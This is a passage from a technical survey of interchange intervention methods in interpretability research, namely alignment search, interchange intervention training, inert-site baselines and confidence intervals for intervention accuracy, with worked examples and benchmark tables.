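The first test missed this because it swapped both words at once. If the subspace holds "taxi" and "car", a swap copies both into the base run, the later layers compute that "taxi" entails "car", and the answer is the same as if the swap had copied the relation. To tell the two cases apart, we have to swap one word at a time. If "vehicle" replaces "taxi", the later layers should compare "vehicle" with "car" and find no entailment. A subspace that held only a yes or no could carry over the source's answer for its own two words, but it couldn't produce the answer for this new pair.

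The 100% IIA was therefore accurate about BERT's answers after a swap, but misleading about what the site contained. BERT had probably not compared the words by layer 9, though the high-level model may still describe how it reaches its judgement.

The conclusion is only probable because this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the equality network. The published scores are again for the training pairs, and here a full rotation of the 768 activations has about 295,000 adjustable parameters, while the researchers had only 10,000 to 24,000 training examples for each high-level model. Some of the fit could therefore be memorisation, for the 100% score as much as for the 0.97.

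### Alignment search in 2026

DAS is still in regular use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses it to look for variables in the language model Llama. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares it with other methods on the MIB benchmark, using only tasks where the model's behavioural accuracy is at least 75%. The table gives the IIA, in percent, in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B for three ways of choosing what to swap.

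| Variable | All activations at one position | Selected neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the correct multiple-choice answer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Position of the correct answer in the list | 68 | 73 | 91 |
| Continent of a city | 62 | 80 | 83 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 59 | 64 |
| Language of a city | 57 | 64 | 70 |
| Carried 1 in two-digit addition | 45 | 58 | 65 |

Swapping all the activations also copies information that the high-level model says should stay the same, which is one reason for its low scores on most variables. DAS helps most with the position of the correct answer. For the carried 1, DAS reaches an IIA of only 65% in Llama and 35% in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Either these models add without a carry, or they have one that no rotated part of a single layer isolates, and we can't tell which from the IIA. Non-linear extensions of DAS score higher on the city attributes,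 but Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible map might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

A full search can take too much computation to be practical, because it needs a separate rotation for every layer, position in the text and subspace size that the researcher wants to try. *HyperDAS* (2025) automates part of this by training a second network to choose the positions and the subspace. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, avoid training rotations. On a set of input pairs, they record how swapping each high-level variable changes the high-level model's answer. They then swap each candidate site in the network on the same pairs and record how the output probabilities change. Swapping a site that carries a variable should change the same answers in the same direction as swapping the variable itself. They match variables with sites using optimal transport,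 a mathematical method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. They use a second set of pairs to decide how many sites to swap and how strongly, and measure IIA on a third.

This method casts doubt on the earlier result for neurons. Chang and colleagues report that PLOT reached an average IIA of 0.993 over ten runs on hierarchical equality, using newly trained networks and only individual neurons as candidates. DAS scored 0.997, so its original success holds up, but it took 184 seconds per run, compared with 4 for PLOT. The networks and test pairs differ from those of 2023, and PLOT can move some neurons more than a plain swap would and others less. But in the run they show in detail, it used only six neurons for one variable and five for the other, with an average strength equal to that of a plain swap. The 2023 score of 0.60 therefore seems to be due more to a poor search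 than to a need for rotated coordinates.

Rotations do matter on another of their tasks, in which a recurrent network adds two four-bit numbers and gets all 256 sums right. DAS finds the network's carries with an IIA of 0.991, while PLOT reaches at most 0.792 with neurons and up to 0.936 when it first works along the directions in which the activations vary most.

The largest test used Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice questions. Chang and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model answered both the base and the source correctly, so behavioural accuracy on these inputs is 100% by construction. With the same model and hypothesis, the average IIA for the position and the letter of the correct answer still ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the search method. An IIA from a search is therefore best read as a lower bound on the best site's score. Running DAS on all 26 layers gave the 0.90 and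 took about eight and a half hours. Using PLOT to choose the layers and running DAS only on those gave 0.875 in 25 minutes.

All these methods need someone to propose the algorithm first. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) contrasts such hypothesis testing with discovering the high-level model from the system itself, and proves that this discovery is possible for a restricted class of systems. *Bucketing the Good Apples* falls between the two approaches, using the failures of one hypothesis to suggest a better one.

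One of its examples is GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on a logic puzzle until it got 99.7% right. The answer is True if facts A and B both hold or if fact C holds. The first high-level model was deliberately crude and had no intermediate variables. Using DAS to search for the answer turned up a site partway through the network with an IIA of about 0.78. The next step was to group the inputs by which ones could exchange states successfully. In one group, A and B were almost never both true, so the answer was almost always the same as C. The site carried C, which often coincides with the answer. This fits the score well, because a site that held only C would have an IIA of about 0.81 when tested as if it held the answer, if each fact is true half the time, independently of the others.

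After a variable for "A and B" was added to the high-level model, DAS found a nearly perfect site for it. Repeating the procedure on an earlier, weaker site for "A and B" led to the separate facts. The result also favours "(A and B) or C" over the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)", which doesn't compute "A and B" as a step.

In another case, the site and the hypothesis were both right for only some inputs. Gemma 2 2B reads ten short statements, such as who filled which cup with which drink, and answers a question about one of them with more than 98% accuracy. The hypothesis was that the model uses the relevant statement's position in the list to find the answer. Exchanging states between two inputs produced the output this hypothesis predicts for only 24% of pairs. These were mainly pairs with questions about the first three statements or the last, and the hypothesis failed for the six in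 between.

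## Training networks to match both the answers and the structure

Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps a network's weights fixed and adjusts where researchers look for a variable. In interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, researchers instead choose the site in advance and train the weights until swaps at that site have the effect that the high-level model predicts. IIT can therefore produce networks that give the same answers but respond differently to swaps, so researchers can check whether behavioural accuracy alone would have revealed the difference.

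### How IIT works

For one variable, a training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a base and a source from the training data.
2. Carry out the swap in the high-level model. The resulting answer becomes the label.
3. Carry out the matching swap in the network.
4. Measure how far the network's output is from the label.
5. Adjust the network's weights by gradient descent to reduce that distance.

In the notation used for IIA, with θ for the weights, the quantity to reduce is

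L(θ) = Σ Loss( M(b ← s), N_θ(b ← s) )

The sum runs over pairs of inputs, and the loss is usually cross-entropy. If the high-level model has several variables, each has its own sum. Researchers also add the ordinary training loss on runs without swaps, so the network learns the task at the same time.

Two different runs contribute to the output after a swap, so both affect the update. Write u(s) for the state that the source run supplies at the site, and r(b) for the state of the rest of the layer in the base run. For a weight θ in the layers before the site, the chain rule gives

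∂Loss/∂θ = ∂Loss/∂u × ∂u(s)/∂θ + ∂Loss/∂r × ∂r(b)/∂θ

A weight before the site gets two corrections from one pair of inputs. The one through the source run trains the site to carry the variable, and the one through the base run trains the rest of the layer to supply everything else the answer needs. The base run's state at the site gets no correction, because the swap discards it. Weights after the site get a single correction, as in ordinary training.

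Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero over all pairs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, in the sense that every single-variable swap matches. This follows because the loss is a sum of terms that can't be negative. If the sum is zero, every term is zero, and a term is zero only if the network's answer matches the label.

With cross-entropy the loss never quite reaches zero, because the network would have to give the right answer a probability of exactly 1. But a looser guarantee follows from the formula. When a swap fails, some other answer is at least as probable as the right one, so the right one has a probability of at most one half and the loss on that pair is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Hence

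IIA ≥ 1 − (average loss per pair) / ln 2

An average loss of 0.07 guarantees an IIA of at least about 90%, but a network can pass every swap and still have a large loss. After its one-step repair, the conjunction network passes all 32 swaps. On the swap it had failed by the widest margin, however, converting its scores to probabilities with the logistic function gives the right answer a probability of only 0.53. The loss on that swap fell from 0.72 to 0.63.

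### Handwritten digits and a pointer

The first of the paper's three experiments used a task called MNIST-PVR. Each input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The answer is the top-right digit if the top-left is 0 to 3, the bottom-left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right if it is 7 to 9. The high-level model has one variable for the value of each digit. Geiger and colleagues paired each variable with the matching quadrant of an early layer in ResNet18, a standard image network.

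In the training set, the top-right digit is never 1, 2 or 3, the bottom-left is never 4, 5 or 6, and the bottom-right is never 0, 7, 8 or 9. The test set measures whether the network generalises to these missing combinations of digit and position.

They compared IIT with two other ways of using the high-level model. In multi-task training, the network is also trained so that a simple classifier can read each digit's value from its quadrant. In data augmentation, they cut a quadrant out of one image, paste it into another and use the high-level model to label the result. Their main version of IIT used typed variables, so a swap can also copy a state between positions, for example from the bottom-left site to the top-right one. All figures are percentages.

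| Training | Behaviour (training set) | IIA (training set) | Behaviour (test set) | IIA (test set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 88.80 | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 89.35 | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Augmentation | 99.40 | 98.90 | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT without typed variables | 99.41 | 99.47 | 0.09 | 16.88 |
| IIT | 99.60 | 99.00 | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.60 | 99.10 | 96.01 | 96.64 |

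On the test set, three methods score above 90% on both behavioural accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy, and the other three fail on both.

The missing combinations probably explain which methods succeed. If a training image has a 2 at the bottom left, a typed swap can copy the state for that 2 into the top-right site. This trains the later layers on a 2 at the top right, even though no training image has one there. Augmentation has a similar effect because it moves pieces of the images. Without typed variables, each site only receives states from its own position, so the network never trains on the missing combinations. The successful methods all use the information that a digit means the same thing in every position, which standard training lacks.

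The standard network's 88.80% on the training set may not show that the network has already computed the digit's value at the chosen site. The site comes after only one convolution, so each point in the layer depends on a small patch of the image, and swapping a quadrant of the layer is almost the same as swapping a quadrant of the picture. The site may hold only a lightly processed image of the digit. IIA can't distinguish that image from the digit's value, for the same reason that it couldn't distinguish two stored words from the relation between them in the BERT experiment on negation. Geiger and colleagues take the result as a sign that ResNet is modular by design, because its convolutions keep information local. They also report that alignments nearer the output didn't work.

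### Commands in a grid world

In the second task, ReaSCAN, the network receives a command to go to an object, such as a red circle, in a small grid and produces the sequence of moves. The high-level model extracts the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target in the grid and computes its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. Geiger and colleagues aligned each property with a block of 25 neurons and each distance with a block of 50.

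Each of the four tests uses a kind of example left out of training: yellow squares, small cylinders, targets to the south-west, or routes of more than ten moves. An output counts as correct only if every move is right. Each table cell shows behavioural accuracy, then interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), both as percentages averaged over three runs.

| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
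|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98 / 44.26 | 41.67 / 35.57 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 5.72 / 0.30 |
| Multi-task | 76.91 / 68.42 | 39.46 / 45.83 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 9.05 / 0.19 |
| IIT | 74.12 / 70.63 | 65.65 / 65.18 | 0.26 / 5.24 | 10.20 / 4.75 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.37 / 70.73 | 74.84 / 75.34 | 14.72 / 11.79 | 25.82 / 8.49 |

The correlation between the two measures is 0.98 across all 16 cells, though much of this comes from the gap between the two easier tests and the two harder ones. It is still about 0.93 within the colour and size tests, but falls to about 0.68 within the direction and length tests.

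On new lengths, multi-task training raised behavioural accuracy from 5.72% to 9.05% while IIA stayed close to zero, so the extra correct answers didn't come with the expected structure at the chosen sites. On new sizes, it raised IIA by ten points while behavioural accuracy fell by two points. That fall is well within the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the structure improved without a measurable gain in behavioural accuracy than that the two measures moved in opposite directions.

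The network that scores best on both measures for new lengths also has a wide gap between them, with 25.82% for behaviour and 8.49% for IIA. Predictions from the high-level model about how this network reacts to a swap would usually be wrong.

### Perfect answers without the expected structure

In these two tasks, ranking the training methods by behavioural accuracy on new inputs gives roughly the same order as ranking them by IIA. MQNLI, the third task, is the clearest case where the behavioural scores alone would be misleading.

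MQNLI is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contain quantifiers, negations, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. In this example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread", and the model combines this relation with the rest of the two sentences to compute the answer.

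After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT only partly represented such relations, so Geiger and colleagues asked whether training it to represent this one fully would solve the task. They aligned the variable with the activations above the verb of the first sentence, trying six layers. They trained on 50,000 base inputs with 20 sources each, aiming for half of the sources to change the correct answer.

IIT brought both behavioural accuracy and IIA to nearly 100% when the site was at layer 6 or later. Sites in the first few layers gave lower accuracy, perhaps because the network needs several layers to gather the words of both phrases in one place.

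For data augmentation, the researchers replaced the verb phrases in one example with those from another and used the high-level model to label the new pair. BERT trained this way also reached near-perfect behavioural accuracy, but its IIA was very low. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures. The augmented network and the IIT network give nearly the same answers but respond very differently to the same interchange intervention.

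Geiger and colleagues conclude that "IIT is necessary for an interpretable model with high-performance", which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. They chose the site in advance, and nothing in augmentation trains a network to store the relation above that verb. The augmented network might compute the same relation at another position or in a rotated part of the layer, which the experiment didn't check. DAS, which appeared a year later, could have tested this. The result does show that perfect answers are no evidence that a network stores the variable at a given site.

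A similar gap has since appeared in networks not trained on swaps. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a flip rate, based on how often an internal intervention changes a model's answer, to measure whether the model relies on symbolic representations. Some models trained on a small vocabulary generalised to new examples but had a low flip rate. The flip rate eventually rose sharply when training continued long after the models had converged, so a model's mechanism can still change well after its accuracy has settled.

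### Does a higher IIA make a network more interpretable?

The 2022 paper concludes that IIT produces more interpretable networks, and defines "interpretable" as realising the target causal model more successfully. A network with higher IIA is therefore more interpretable by definition. The comparison also favours IIT because IIT trains a network on the quantity used to score it, although the researchers measure it on new data. The paper doesn't test whether people understand the networks better or predict their behaviour more accurately.

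The MNIST-PVR results limit the paper's stronger claim that a high IIA justifies reasoning about the high-level model instead of the network. The claim holds only for inputs like those used to measure IIA. IIT without typed variables produced the highest training-set IIA in the table, 99.47%, but the high-level model's predictions of this network's answers would have been wrong for more than 99.9% of the test images.

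The usefulness of a high IIA also depends on whether the hypothesis is worth matching. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher has to supply the high-level model in IIT. If that model is wrong, IIT trains the network to be wrong in the same way. Esponera and Cinà (2025) give this warning in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, where they apply IIT with a high-level model known to be inexact.

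Esponera and Cinà's network predicts the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes after breakfast. The high-level model has 13 variables, such as the amount of glucose in the stomach, and the network has one module for each. The model comes from a simulator of glucose and insulin, versions of which the US regulator has accepted for research. To make the simulator fit a network with no feedback loops, they removed some of its terms, which noticeably changed the simulator's predictions.

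They reported prediction error and swap loss separately. With the simplified simulator, IIT gave a lower typical prediction error than standard training at all four time horizons, from 30 minutes to two hours, but the results overlapped and the sample was too small for a significance test. The swap loss fell during training but didn't reach zero. It was highest for the modules representing glucose in the blood plasma, in the tissues and under the skin. Swap loss can therefore show where the network follows the simulator least well, which prediction error alone can't do.

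When the original simulator was the high-level model, none of the four network designs improved on every error measure at every horizon. The better fit therefore came with a model that had lost feedback loops important in real patients. Matching the simulator is useful to a doctor only to the extent that the simulator is right, and a swap test against the same simulator can't establish that.

### Parts of the network outside the alignment

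Another limitation of IIT is that it only swaps the sites in the alignment. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that other parts of the network can still affect the output, even when every aligned swap succeeds. Their example is a network that computes 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the intended algorithm.

We can build such a network by making its output the sum of A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. The high-level model has a single variable, equal to 3x + 2, which we align with A. In a normal run B and C cancel, so the answer is always right. Copying A from a run on 4 into a run on 1 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the high-level model predicts. Behavioural accuracy and IIA are both 100%. But B also affects the output, even though it plays no part in the hypothesis. Copying B from the run on 4 into the run on 1 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the answer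 should have stayed at 5.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for these other parts:

strictness loss = Σ Loss( y_b, N_θ(b ← s at an unaligned site) )

Here y_b is the correct answer for the base. The network must keep that answer when a swap changes a part that the algorithm doesn't use. Gupta and colleagues also define strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA), the share of such swaps that leave the output unchanged.

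This requirement suits alignments in which the high-level model represents every component that should affect the output. It doesn't suit the MNIST-PVR experiment, where the layers after the early layer are outside the alignment but have to affect the output because they do the rest of the computation.

InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known algorithms for testing interpretability methods, meets that condition. For 85 of them, the high-level model comes from Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Unlike trained transformers, these compiled ones have mostly zero weights, so Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to train new transformers to follow them. Each attention head or feed-forward block in the compiled transformer has a counterpart in the same layer of the new one, and the new transformer's remaining heads are supposed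 to be idle.

The researchers trained the 16 main networks with SIIT until IIA and SIIA both reached 100% on validation data. They also trained a comparison set without the strictness loss, and these networks reached 100% IIA too. The researchers then swapped each component separately and counted how often the answer changed. In the comparison networks, many components outside the intended algorithm had a large effect. In the SIIT networks, no such component changed the answer in more than 9% of swaps, and nearly all of them had no effect. In 11 of the 16 SIIT networks, the typical component inside the algorithm changed the answer every time. The comparison shows that a network can reach 100% IIA while doing part of its computation outside the intended algorithm.

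The SIIT networks did less well under interventions that were not part of their training. When Gupta and colleagues replaced every component outside the algorithm with its average activation, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. They also found that setting single components to zero sometimes changed the answer. They acknowledge that the intended circuits may not describe the networks entirely accurately, though such interventions can also push activations far from their usual values.

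InterpBench reports behavioural accuracy, IIA and SIIA for the networks added later. The network that counts how often each token occurs in its input scores 100%, 99.919% and 99.623% respectively. The training method for these networks differs slightly because it often swaps several unaligned parts at once. With single swaps, a network could learn to keep a backup part that becomes active only when the swap changes another part.

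### Known answers for testing other methods

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists IIT among the ways to create networks with a predetermined explanation, which researchers can use to check interpretability methods. This has become one of IIT's main uses. For *MIB*, researchers used SIIT to train a six-layer transformer to work out who received something in sentences about two people. Training took 70 hours on one high-end processor. Because the circuit's connections are known, the researchers could count how many of them a method finds.

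*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests three circuit-finding methods on the 16 main InterpBench networks. For each method, between 72% and 81% of the errors were missed connections, and the rest were false ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components in 84 such networks to test whether AI agents can work out what each component does.

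Training does not reliably produce these networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applies SIIT to 30 further combinations of model and task, and keeps only the 8 whose results pass a check. The tests also depend on the networks' known answers being correct, and researchers have confirmed those answers mainly with the type of swap used in training.

### Training an explainer to follow a classifier

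*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) applies IIT with a neural network in place of the hand-written algorithm. It aims to explain the decisions of classifiers that take text and images together as input, for example to judge whether a meme is offensive. A small language model writes an explanation based on the classifier's internal state. A copy of the classifier's final layers then processes the language model's output and has to reach the same label as the original classifier.

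The IIT loss compares the original final layers with their copy. Each training step overwrites a random 20% of the neurons in both with states from another input, and the loss penalises any difference between the two outputs. The original classifier stays frozen.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compare answers using the F1 score, a common measure of agreement between two sets of labels. Instead of reporting IIA, they alter the internal state that the explainer receives until the classifier would choose another label, then check whether the explainer makes the same change. The altered state sometimes makes the explainer produce no usable label, so their composite score combines the share of usable outputs with the agreement between those outputs and the classifier's labels.

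For one classifier on a set of hateful memes, the language model trained only to write explanations had an F1 of 99.00%, and the full method raised it to 99.30%. The composite score rose much more, from 18.16% to 52.65%. As in MQNLI, the systems agreed on ordinary inputs even though they reacted very differently to an internal change.

The details weaken the case that the explainer had learned the classifier's structure. The share of altered states for which the explainer gave a usable label rose from 10.20% to 50.10%, but agreement with the classifier among those labels fell from 83.00% to 55.40%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of IIT, because the full method includes a loss for imitating the classifier's answers and a penalty that keeps the copied weights close to the originals.

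Across four classifiers and three datasets, the full method had the best composite score in 10 of 12 cases. In one of the exceptions, a classifier tested on a meme dataset, the full method scored 25.06%, while imitation without the IIT loss or the weight penalty scored 45.23%. All the results come from a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

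## Which inputs are paired, and what an ineffective swap scores

IIA depends partly on which pairs of inputs researchers test. Many pairs reveal little because the high-level model predicts that the swap will leave the answer unchanged. If the network answers the base input correctly, a swap that has no effect passes these tests.

### The score of a site that does nothing

Suppose a site is inert, meaning that overwriting it never affects the network's answer. Then N(b ← s) = N(b) for every pair. If the network also has perfect behavioural accuracy, N(b) = M(b), so the swap counts as a success exactly when M(b ← s) = M(b). Call a pair output-changing if M(b ← s) ≠ M(b), and let c be the share of such pairs. Then

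inert-site score = 1 − c

If the network makes mistakes, the inert-site score is the share of pairs for which N(b) = M(b ← s). Researchers can count these pairs from ordinary runs.

In the conjunction network, testing V1 means taking p from the source and q from the base. The swap should change the answer only if q is True in the base and the two inputs have different values of p. That happens in 4 of the 16 pairs, so an inert site would succeed on the other 12 and score 75%. The same holds for V2. Across both variables, the network's IIA of 81.25% is 26 successes out of 32, only two more than an inert site would get.

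The table groups the 32 swaps by their predicted effect and shows how many succeed. These counts are calculated from the published weights, and Geiger and colleagues do not report them.

| Predicted effect | Swaps | Conjunction network | Inert site | Answering False after every swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False becomes True | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True becomes False | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| No change | 24 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
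| Total | 32 | 26 | 24 | 24 |

On the eight pairs where the swap should change the output, the conjunction network scores 50%. Swapping at a site that has no effect on the output would score 0%, so the network's neurons clearly affect the answer. But the swaps succeed only where the answer should become False. A network that answered False after every swap would also score 50% on these pairs, so the successes are weak evidence that the neurons represent p and q.

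The inert-site score varies greatly between tasks. In hierarchical equality with three shapes, swapping "w = x" should change the answer whenever w = x is true for one input and false for the other. If all 81 inputs are equally likely, this happens in 4/9 of pairs, so the inert-site score is about 56%. If the researcher balances the inputs so that w = x half the time, the score is 50%. For a network that adds three digits, the inert-site score for the sum of the first two is only 6.7%, because two random pairs of digits rarely have the same sum. An IIA of 81% would be much more impressive for this sum than in the conjunction network.

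### Counting only output-changing pairs

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues focused on pairs that change the output, which they called "impactful", to isolate the causal effect of their interventions. They took 1,000 examples that their BERT-based network for sentence entailment judged correctly and tried all one million ordered pairs at each candidate site. The success rates they mapped across the network count only interventions that change the label.

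By this measure, only a few sites carried the relation between the two sentences' object noun phrases in a form that the network used, although probes found information about that relation at nearly every site. Geiger and colleagues also looked for the largest group of examples that could all exchange states successfully, but for this search they required only one output-changing pair in the group. A large group could therefore consist mostly of pairs for which the swap was not supposed to change the output.

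*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) goes further and uses only pairs for which the predicted answer differs from the original, such as "cat" instead of "dog". This makes any effect visible, but it removes a useful check. In a task with two possible answers, a swap that flips the answer whatever the source contains would score 100% on output-changing pairs. It would fail every pair where the answer should stay the same. The two groups of pairs therefore need separate scores, which combine into IIA as follows:

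IIA = c × score on output-changing pairs + (1 − c) × score on the other pairs

For the conjunction network, this is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 91.7% = 81.25%.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A swap may also alter something the test question doesn't cover. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test for this by asking a language model several questions about the same entity. Suppose part of the network's state seems to represent a city's continent. Copying that part from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" into a run on "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from Europe to Asia. Copying it into a run on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French.

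The benchmark's *Cause* score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute. *Iso*, short for isolation, is the share after which the model still gives the base's value for a non-target attribute, averaged over all such attributes. The *Disentangle* score is the mean of *Cause* and *Iso*. The data cover five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each.

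Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B mainly on prompts that it answered correctly. For entities held out from training, replacing the whole state at the chosen position gave a Disentangle score of 40.5%. DAS reached 56.5%, and multi-task DAS, which also trains the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged, reached 60.1%.

Averaging the two scores again gives an inert site a substantial score. If the model answers every prompt correctly and the two entities differ in the target attribute, a swap with no effect scores 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, for an average of 50%. A score of 56.5% is only 6.5 points above this baseline, and the two component scores are more informative than their mean. Huang and colleagues plot them separately and find that swapping a larger subspace generally raises Cause and lowers Iso. *SAEBench* (2025), a later benchmark, also averages a cause score and an isolation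 score.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Intervening on the subspaces that DAS found for other city attributes also changed the continent and the time zone. Multi-task DAS largely prevented this, but it couldn't separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs of attributes, so the difficulty may come from how the model stores them.

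*Bucketing the Good Apples* shows how much the choice of pairs can affect IIA. In Llama 3.1 8B, the subspace that multi-task DAS found for a city's language had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. The researchers then grouped cities whose states were interchangeable. One group was mostly English-speaking cities and another mostly Spanish-speaking ones, and each had an IIA of about 98%, from which the researchers conclude that the subspace is faithful within those languages. But swapping the language of two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a site with no effect on the output would also score nearly 100% within such a group. The 98% is therefore little evidence that the subspace represents language.

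### Comparing a swap with one that carries no information about the variable

Copying a state from one run into another may change the answer regardless of what the state represents. To separate this general effect from the variable's effect, Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, compares each intervention with a null, a similar intervention that carries no information about the variable's identity.

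The experiments use multiple-choice questions with a cue saying that an expert chose a particular wrong answer. In three language models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their choice. Eftekharizadeh asks whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the cue.

One test copied internal states from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it. The measured output shifted by 0.194 when the copied states came from a prompt with the original cue, and by 0.189 when the cue named a different option. Almost all of the shift was therefore a general effect of copying states.

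In another test, researchers looked for a direction in the activations that represents which option the cue named, then erased or replaced the activations' component along it. The two null baselines were a random direction matched to the typical spread of the activations and the result of repeating the whole fitting procedure with scrambled cue labels.

In the strongest case, the fitted direction predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95 and had a clearly larger effect than the random direction. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. Someone who had compared the fitted direction only with a random one would have accepted the result.

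Eftekharizadeh counts an effect as specific to the variable only if its confidence interval excludes zero, the null reproduces less than half of it even at the upper end of a 95% interval, and the null's own effect is close to zero. A fourth model met these conditions on one measure, but the real intervention and its null changed the activations by different amounts, which might explain the difference in their effects. Failing the test means only that the experiment hasn't established the claim, because the model could use the cue in a way that the intervention missed.

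A similar check for IIA uses sources that have the same value of the variable as the base but differ in other ways. The conjunction network fails this check. Copying H1 from "True, False" into "True, True" should not change the answer, since p is True in both, but the answer becomes False.

### When the tested inputs can't separate two hypotheses

Even a perfect score on output-changing pairs can support the wrong hypothesis. Suppose a network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. One hidden neuron copies x₁, the output copies that neuron, and x₂ has no effect. A researcher believes that the output depends on x₂, and tests only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their high-level model has one intermediate variable, which copies x₂, and the alignment pairs it with the hidden neuron.

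This false model gives the right answer on both inputs. It also predicts the result of all four swaps, two of which change the output, because x₁ equals x₂ in each source. Behavioural accuracy and IIA are therefore both 100%. If the test included all four possible inputs, the network would agree with the false model on only two of them, and on 8 of the 16 swaps.

The false model gives the wrong account of how the network works even when x₁ and x₂ are equal, because x₂ plays no part in producing the answer. Researchers can limit their claim to equal inputs, which protects people from relying on the model's predictions elsewhere but doesn't correct this error. Stating such a condition can still be reasonable for other explanations, since networks often learn procedures that work only on typical inputs, and it would be too strict to reject every explanation that fails on unusual ones.

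Another reply is that no method could avoid the problem without assumptions about untested inputs. For any finite set of inputs, someone could build a second network that works identically on all of them and differently on one more. Testing more inputs therefore helps only if the added inputs distinguish between hypotheses. Adding (1, 0) to the test, which is equivalent to changing x₂ on its own, would expose the mistake about x₂, but it would not rule out every other coincidence in the data.

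The problem also occurs in trained networks. For example, the network for grids of handwritten digits had near-perfect IIA, but this fell sharply on combinations missing from the network's training set.

### How many independent tests there are

An IIA estimated from sampled pairs needs a margin of error. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), for instance, reports averages over 400 held-out pairs with error bars of one standard error. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error of a success rate is at most 2.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction.

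That calculation is too optimistic if the same inputs appear in many pairs. Suppose 10% of inputs have states that cause a swap to fail whenever they are the source, regardless of the base, and all other swaps succeed. The true IIA is 90%. A researcher draws 50 inputs and tests all 2,500 ordered pairs. Treating the swaps as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. But the result depends entirely on how many of the 50 inputs have these states, so the correct standard error is 4.2 points.

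*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, applies several changes to each test item. Because changes to the same item share its content, the study estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling items rather than individual changes. Interchange interventions likewise share content, through both the base and the source. An interval for IIA should therefore reflect how much the score would vary with a new set of inputs. One way to estimate this is to resample the inputs and keep the pairs among them.

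*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports 384 swaps in a multimodal language model, none of which produced the predicted answer. The swaps come from only 16 pairs of problems, each tested at 24 combinations of location and setting, and the paper warns against treating them as 384 independent problems. With no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 0.8% for 384 independent trials, but about 17% for 16.

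Testing every possible pair, as with the 81 inputs of hierarchical equality, eliminates sampling error for that network and site. To support a claim about how networks of this kind usually solve the task, the researcher still needs to test several trained networks.

### Intervals for tests that respond to earlier results

Researchers often check their results partway through, stop when the evidence looks strong enough, or look for more cases like the failures they have found. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that they do none of these things. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts statistical methods that allow for these practices.

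IIA is an average over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and the researcher first states which ones. One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much the choice can matter. It compares a network that recognises handwritten digits with a smaller version that keeps 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The two networks agreed on 99.0% of trials when each of those neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

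For n independent trials, with n fixed in advance, the true IIA lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the estimate with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 trials, that is 4.3 percentage points. To allow for checking after every trial, Asiaee replaces δ at trial n with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller error probabilities add up to δ over all possible values of n, so the interval is valid whenever the researcher stops. The price is a wider interval, 9.5 points after 1,000 trials.

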